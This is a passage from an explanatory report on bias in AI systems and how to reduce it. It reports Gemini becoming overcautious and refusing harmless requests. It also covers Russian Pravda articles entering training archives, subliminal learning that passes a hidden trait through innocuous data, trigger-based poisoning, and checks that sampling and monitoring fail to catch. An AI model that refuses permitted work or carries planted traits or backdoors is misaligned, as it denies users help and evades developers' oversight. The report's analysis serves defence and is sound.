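Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues showed that Pravda had changed any model's weights. A chatbot that links to an article has usually found it through a web search, and its developer can block the site without retraining the model. But NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding new addresses and copies its claims from other outlets, so developers would have to keep blocking sites indefinitely.

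In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, searched for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all the articles were in one release, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

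An archived page doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data. DFRLab gave Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. But in the same test, it didn't reproduce text from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, perhaps because Meta had filtered them out. DFRLab couldn't run a proper test for Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

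DFRLab's findings don't justify its confidence that Pravda's presence in the archive "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". A model that can complete an article from its first sentence has memorised it, but a chatbot may still not present the article's claim as true to someone who asks. DFRLab also cites the 250-document study, but those documents taught a response to a trigger, whereas Pravda's articles have to compete with other reporting. The risk is greatest for claims that only Pravda has covered, and for smaller developers who train on public archives without much filtering.

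### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Filtering works only if the harmful text looks harmful. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a case where it doesn't. They called it subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the method:

1. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The lists never mentioned cats.
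3. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes gave an enthusiastic answer about cats.

A person who read the numbers would have had no reason to remove them. One possible explanation is that the teacher's trait slightly changes which numbers it generates, and training the student to imitate them shifts its weights in the same direction as the teacher's. This would also explain why the trait generally passed on only when both models had started from the same base model or a closely matched one. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open model from the Qwen family. Another team later found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

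The result matters for bias because developers often train models on text written by other models. If the teacher was prejudiced, the student might pick up the prejudice even after developers deleted every offensive sentence from the teacher's output. This could happen by accident, or a tamperer could do it deliberately. So far this is an extrapolation, since a fondness for cats is much simpler than a prejudice against a group of job applicants.

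The effect may also depend on how developers train the student. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a cheap and popular form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that's right, a developer could avoid the problem by adjusting all the weights, at greater cost. Outsiders can't easily check this for the OpenAI models, where the effect was most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

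## Methods for reducing bias, with worked numbers

A developer can reduce bias when choosing what a system predicts, preparing its data, training it or turning its scores into decisions. Tampering requires other defences, because cleaning up old hiring records won't stop an employee from editing a chatbot's prompt.

| Stage | What the developer changes | Bias it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The label the system learns to predict | A poor design choice, and prejudice stored in old labels |
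| Data | The features, or how much each example counts | Prejudice and gaps in the data |
| Training | The measure of error | Bias from the data, and an error measure that neglects small groups |
| Output | The thresholds, or a chatbot's instructions and filters | Unequal results from any route, though the cause remains |
| Operation | Who can edit the system, and what staff check afterwards | Tampering |

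### Choosing a better target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that helped American hospitals pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

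The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, probably because of poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination. The developer had used cost as a proxy for illness, so even perfect predictions of cost would have understated how ill Black patients were.

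Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models, again without race, and gave each a different label. For the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest, the results were:

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
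| Chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the program and found more of the illness that the program was meant to manage. It was worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that wants to save money has some reason to predict cost.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used illnesses that a hospital would not yet know about when making its predictions, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

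The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Its Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to replace the label with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758:

(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 = 84%

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data largely resolve the concern about using a single centre. Other companies' tools may differ, though predicting cost was standard in the industry.

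Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those whom the illness model rated sickest would have given 26.9%. The recruits who followed biased hiring advice similarly did little to correct its bias.

### Why deleting a column is not enough

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, measured how deleting a trait from the data affects bias. They used US census data to train a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of men it put in the high-income group was 16.48 percentage points higher than the share of women. After they deleted sex from the data, the gap was 16.65 points.

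The remaining data still recorded whether someone was a "husband" or a "wife", which reveals their sex almost perfectly. Deleting sex did help in Dutch census data, where the gap between men and women in predictions of who had a prestigious job fell from 34.9 to 17.9 points. An engineer therefore has to measure the effect of a deletion, which requires keeping a record of each person's sex or race somewhere.

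### Reweighing the examples

Reweighing leaves every record as it is but makes some count more than others during training. Suppose the imaginary college has 100 old applications. It accepted 36 of the 60 applicants in group A (60%) and 12 of the 40 in group B (30%), or 48 in all. If group had made no difference, it would have accepted 48% of each. The weight for each kind of case is the number there would then have been, divided by the number there actually were:

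| | Expected | Actual | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | 28.8 | 36 | 0.8 |
| A, rejected | 31.2 | 24 | 1.3 |
| B, accepted | 19.2 | 12 | 1.6 |
| B, rejected | 20.8 | 28 | 0.74 |

A mistake about an accepted applicant from group B now costs the system twice as much as a mistake about one from group A. The weighted acceptance rates are equal:

A: (36 × 0.8) / 60 = 48%

B: (12 × 1.6) / 40 = 48%

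Reweighing removes the advantage of using proxies for an applicant's group. Before reweighing, a system that accepted everyone in A and rejected everyone in B would have matched 36 + 28 = 64 of the 100 decisions, compared with 52 for rejecting everybody. After reweighing, it matches 28.8 + 20.8 = 49.6, which is worse than rejecting everybody, so a home district that reveals only an applicant's group no longer helps the system match the decisions.

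Kamiran and Calders also tried "massaging" the data, which means changing the labels. The college would turn eight rejections in group B into acceptances and eight acceptances in group A into rejections, starting with the borderline cases. This is harder to defend, because the college would be training its system on decisions it never made.

A third version copies some borderline cases and drops others. On the census data, it cut the decision tree's gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been right about 76.3% of the time, so the tree lost roughly 18% of its advantage over that baseline (1.75 / 9.75).

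Whether such a loss of accuracy matters depends on the label. If prejudiced selectors produced the labels, as at St George's, a model that matches them less often may be an improvement. But men in the census really did earn more, so a model that predicts equal incomes for men and women is wrong. Reweighing also assumes that both groups deserve the same acceptance rate, which may not be true.

### Constraints and separate thresholds

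A developer can also add a penalty for unequal results to the sum that training tries to make as small as possible:

total = error + (strength × gap between groups)

Suppose one model has an error of 10% and a gap of 20 percentage points, and another has an error of 12% and a gap of 5 points. Training minimizes a total, which is the error plus the gap multiplied by a strength. With a strength of 0.1, the totals are 0.12 and 0.125, so training favors the first model. With a strength of 0.5, they are 0.20 and 0.145, so it favors the second. The developer can't determine the right strength from the data. The gap can also reopen when new people apply, as may have happened at pymetrics.

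Setting a separate pass mark for each group is simpler. If a pass mark of 70 admits 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, lowering it to 62 for group B might admit 50 from that group too. Kamiran and Calders found that this reduces accuracy only slightly at first, because the decisions that change are the ones with the lowest model confidence. But an applicant who scores 65 is now admitted only if they are in group B.

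That difference creates a legal risk as well as raising a moral objection. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Reweighing carries less legal risk because the finished system does not need data on anyone's group, though a court might still ask why the developer chose those weights. A safer approach is to train several models and, among those that predict about equally well, use the one with the smallest gap.

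### Why fairness measures conflict

COMPAS is a score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either race. Both were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a formula:

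false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

- **The base rate (p)** is the share of the group for whom the prediction would be true.
- **The precision (v)** is the share of positive predictions that are right.
- **The miss rate (m)** is the share of true cases that the system fails to pick out.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of people for whom the prediction would be false but whom the system picks out anyway.

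Suppose a college's system predicts who would pass its course. In both of two groups, 80% of its positive predictions are right, and it misses 20% of those who would pass. In the first group half the applicants would pass, and in the second a fifth would:

First group: (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 20%

Second group: (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 5%

Counting people gives the same answer:

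| Out of 1,000 applicants | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would pass | 500 | 200 |
| Selected, would pass | 400 | 160 |
| Selected, would fail | 100 | 40 |
| Would fail | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

Applicants who would fail are four times as likely to get a place if they are in the first group, although the system is equally precise for both groups. The selection rates are 50% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.4, far below the four-fifths threshold.

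The college could try to lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5%. If 80% of its selections must still be right, the formula gives a miss rate of 80%, so the system would turn away 400 of the 500 people who would have passed. To avoid that, the college must let precision differ between the groups. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

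In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real ratio was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the White defendants who did.

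The arithmetic doesn't show which measure matters. A false positive benefits a college applicant but can take away a defendant's freedom, so there is a strong case for watching false positives closely in court. The base rates may also be unsound. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that criminal records can reflect biased policing. If police catch a larger share of one group's offenders, the recorded base rates will differ even if both groups offend at the same rate, and a system that satisfies any of these measures can preserve the bias.

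### Correcting language models

A language model that answers freely has no single label or threshold to adjust. Developers usually start by training it on feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices, with the same curve that GRADE used for admissions:

chance of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

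If 60% of raters prefer an answer that avoids a stereotype to one that doesn't, the preferred answer's score ends up about 0.4 higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with higher scores. If little else constrains the training, the chatbot will give the preferred kind of answer nearly every time, although 40% of the raters disagreed. Feedback can therefore suppress prejudice that a model learned from the web, but it can also turn a slight preference among the raters into a strong one in the chatbot.

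Telling a model not to discriminate takes little effort, but the results from 2025 and 2026 are uneven. The instruction worked in Karvonen and Marks's simplest hiring test but not in their more realistic ones, and a similar instruction increased one small model's racial bias in admissions. Correcting the numbers a model computes internally worked better for hiring, but most employers don't have the access to the model that this requires.

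Filters act last and can block an offensive answer whatever caused it. They can also block harmless ones, as Zo's did when a user mentioned being Muslim.

Tests before release can show which of these measures a model still needs. To check for political bias, a tester can ask the model for the best case for a policy and the best case against it, then compare the answers. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and it never gave only a right-leaning view.

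That is a marked tilt, and it suggests that training on feedback had not made either model politically balanced. How serious it is depends on the issues and on who classified the answers. Always taking one side is hard to defend on questions of values, but on factual questions the evidence may favour one side, and giving both sides equal weight would then be less accurate.

### Gemini's image errors

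In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had asked for historical figures such as popes, Vikings and America's founders, and Gemini had changed their race or sex.

Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people for requests such as football players, but had not allowed for requests that should clearly not show a range. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

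Google was trying to solve a real problem, which is that image generators can exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 85% of a country's nurses are women. A generator that always draws the most likely nurse will draw 100 women in 100 pictures. One that matches the workforce will draw 85, and one that Google had tuned for balance might draw 50. People can reasonably disagree about whether 85 or 50 is better, because "a nurse" could be anyone. "A pope" is different because there is a record of who the popes were, so a picture of one can be historically inaccurate.

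Google's designers evidently applied a remedy for the first kind of request to the second. A test that measured only how varied the pictures were would have given these mistaken results a high score. Google also needed to test requests for which varied pictures were wrong. According to NPR (2024), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had "shown bias" and promised better evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

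### A remedy or a new bias?

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order on the AI that federal agencies buy, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order treats corrections for race and sex as a source of bias. It cites the altered historical figures in the Gemini pictures and a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but complied for other races.

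Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

There is a good case for part of this. A model that generates praise for the achievements of every race but one fails a counterfactual test, whatever its developer intended. An applicant who loses a place to someone with a lower mark has a grievance that doesn't depend on party politics. Corrections also give power to the people who design them, usually a small team that the public didn't choose.

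The opposing argument is that an uncorrected system isn't neutral, because it keeps any bias in its data. Kusner and Loftus argue that if most of the data are biased, researchers who delete race must either discard nearly all the data or keep the bias. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

The order's wording gives some support to that worry. It objects, among other things, to AI models incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Kusner and Loftus attribute Black patients' lower medical costs to systemic racism in access to treatment. If a developer trained a chatbot to avoid the concept, the two principles would conflict, because the chatbot's account of the hospital study would leave out an explanation that the researchers' evidence partly supports.

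Ignoring group membership can also make predictions less accurate. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although male drivers had more accidents. Kamiran and Calders cite this as a legal decision to give up some accuracy for equal treatment.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all corrections as the same. The objection to adjusting for group hardly applies to the repaired hospital score, which never used race and measured illness better. It applies most strongly to separate thresholds for different groups. Reweighing falls between the two, and is easiest to justify when independent evidence shows that the old decisions were unfair, as it did at St George's.

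The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) drops the phrase "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) from the neutrality principle, which makes its wording more even-handed. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents about a model, and may ask for its system prompt, its filters and the results of tests with paired political questions. The US Energy Department made purchasing rules of this kind mandatory throughout the department (DOE, 2026). The Pentagon issued guidance to its own buyers in October, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

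The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, has said that the government's draft contract terms are difficult to implement. It argues that language models work with probabilities and can't be perfectly accurate, and it wants the terms to require only "commercially reasonable" efforts. This is a fair objection to punishing a company for a single wrong answer but a poor one to disclosure, because a company can show an agency its system prompt without guaranteeing that every reply is accurate.

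### Defences against tampering

Change control is a more direct defence against edits like the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, which none of the statistical methods above would have stopped. A second person approves every edit to a prompt, and the software records who made it. Before the edit goes live, an automatic test runs the same few hundred questions through the old and new versions and flags answers that have changed.

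The controls have to cover everything the software adds to the model's input. In July, an update restored old instructions, at least one of which was not in xAI's published prompts. A developer can guard against this by logging the exact text the live model receives and comparing it with the approved version.

For training data, the equivalent is provenance, a record of where each document came from and when. Reading samples won't do the job for a large collection. If an attacker hides 250 documents among 100 million and staff read 10,000 at random, their chance of reading even one is about:

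10,000 × 250 / 100,000,000 = 2.5%

In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, reading only 300 gives a much better chance:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

Staff would still have to recognise the example as poison. With good records, a developer can limit how many documents come from one source, or remove a source and retrain once someone finds a problem. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, complains that developers describe their data too vaguely for outsiders to check. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, for example, refers to "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners and users. The budget office's rules don't require companies to name their sources.

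Monitoring after release catches some of what gets through. Suppose an unauthorised line makes a chatbot raise one political subject in 10% of its replies to unrelated questions. A program that asks 20 unrelated questions every ten minutes has a good chance of noticing in the first round:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The same program would miss a backdoor that needs a trigger. Reports from users can fill some of that gap. Hickok objects that the federal rules send complaints about a model to its seller, which has an interest in playing them down. The rules also require agencies to give their own staff a way to report bad outputs, so the seller need not be the only one that receives reports. But neither channel is public, and one agency may not learn what another has found.

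### Evidence from systems in use

Most evidence for these methods comes from stored data or experiments. The 84% improvement in the hospital software, for example, comes from the manufacturer's records. When Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, they and the manufacturer still hoped to use a better label in a future version of the software, so the study can't show whether more of the sickest patients got help.

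pymetrics provides a large test of debiasing in real use, and the result was mixed, with little adverse impact overall but plenty in particular jobs. Nobody ran the same models without the debiasing, so it may have prevented much worse gaps or achieved very little. Some newer language models also did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in Gao and colleagues' interview test, but outsiders can't tell which part of OpenAI's training made the difference.

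The clearest and simplest success in a live system came when xAI corrected Grok's prompt, and Grok stopped bringing up "white genocide" within hours. This shows that it is useful to be able to undo a change quickly. It doesn't show that reviews prevent further problems, since the July incident happened after xAI had promised them.

Government purchasing rules have produced little public evidence so far. Hickok notes that the rules let companies evaluate their own models, and that officials have said the government's shared AI service has no safeguards beyond those its suppliers provide. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the budget office that buying Grok violated the neutrality requirement, but as of March 2026 federal agencies were still expanding their use of it.

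In medicine, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported in 2024 that there was still no agreed numerical method for routinely checking whether models in use were biased. A hospital group could get better evidence about its own software by switching its sites to a new label in random order. It could then spend a few months comparing how ill the chosen patients were, and how they fared, at sites with the old and new versions.
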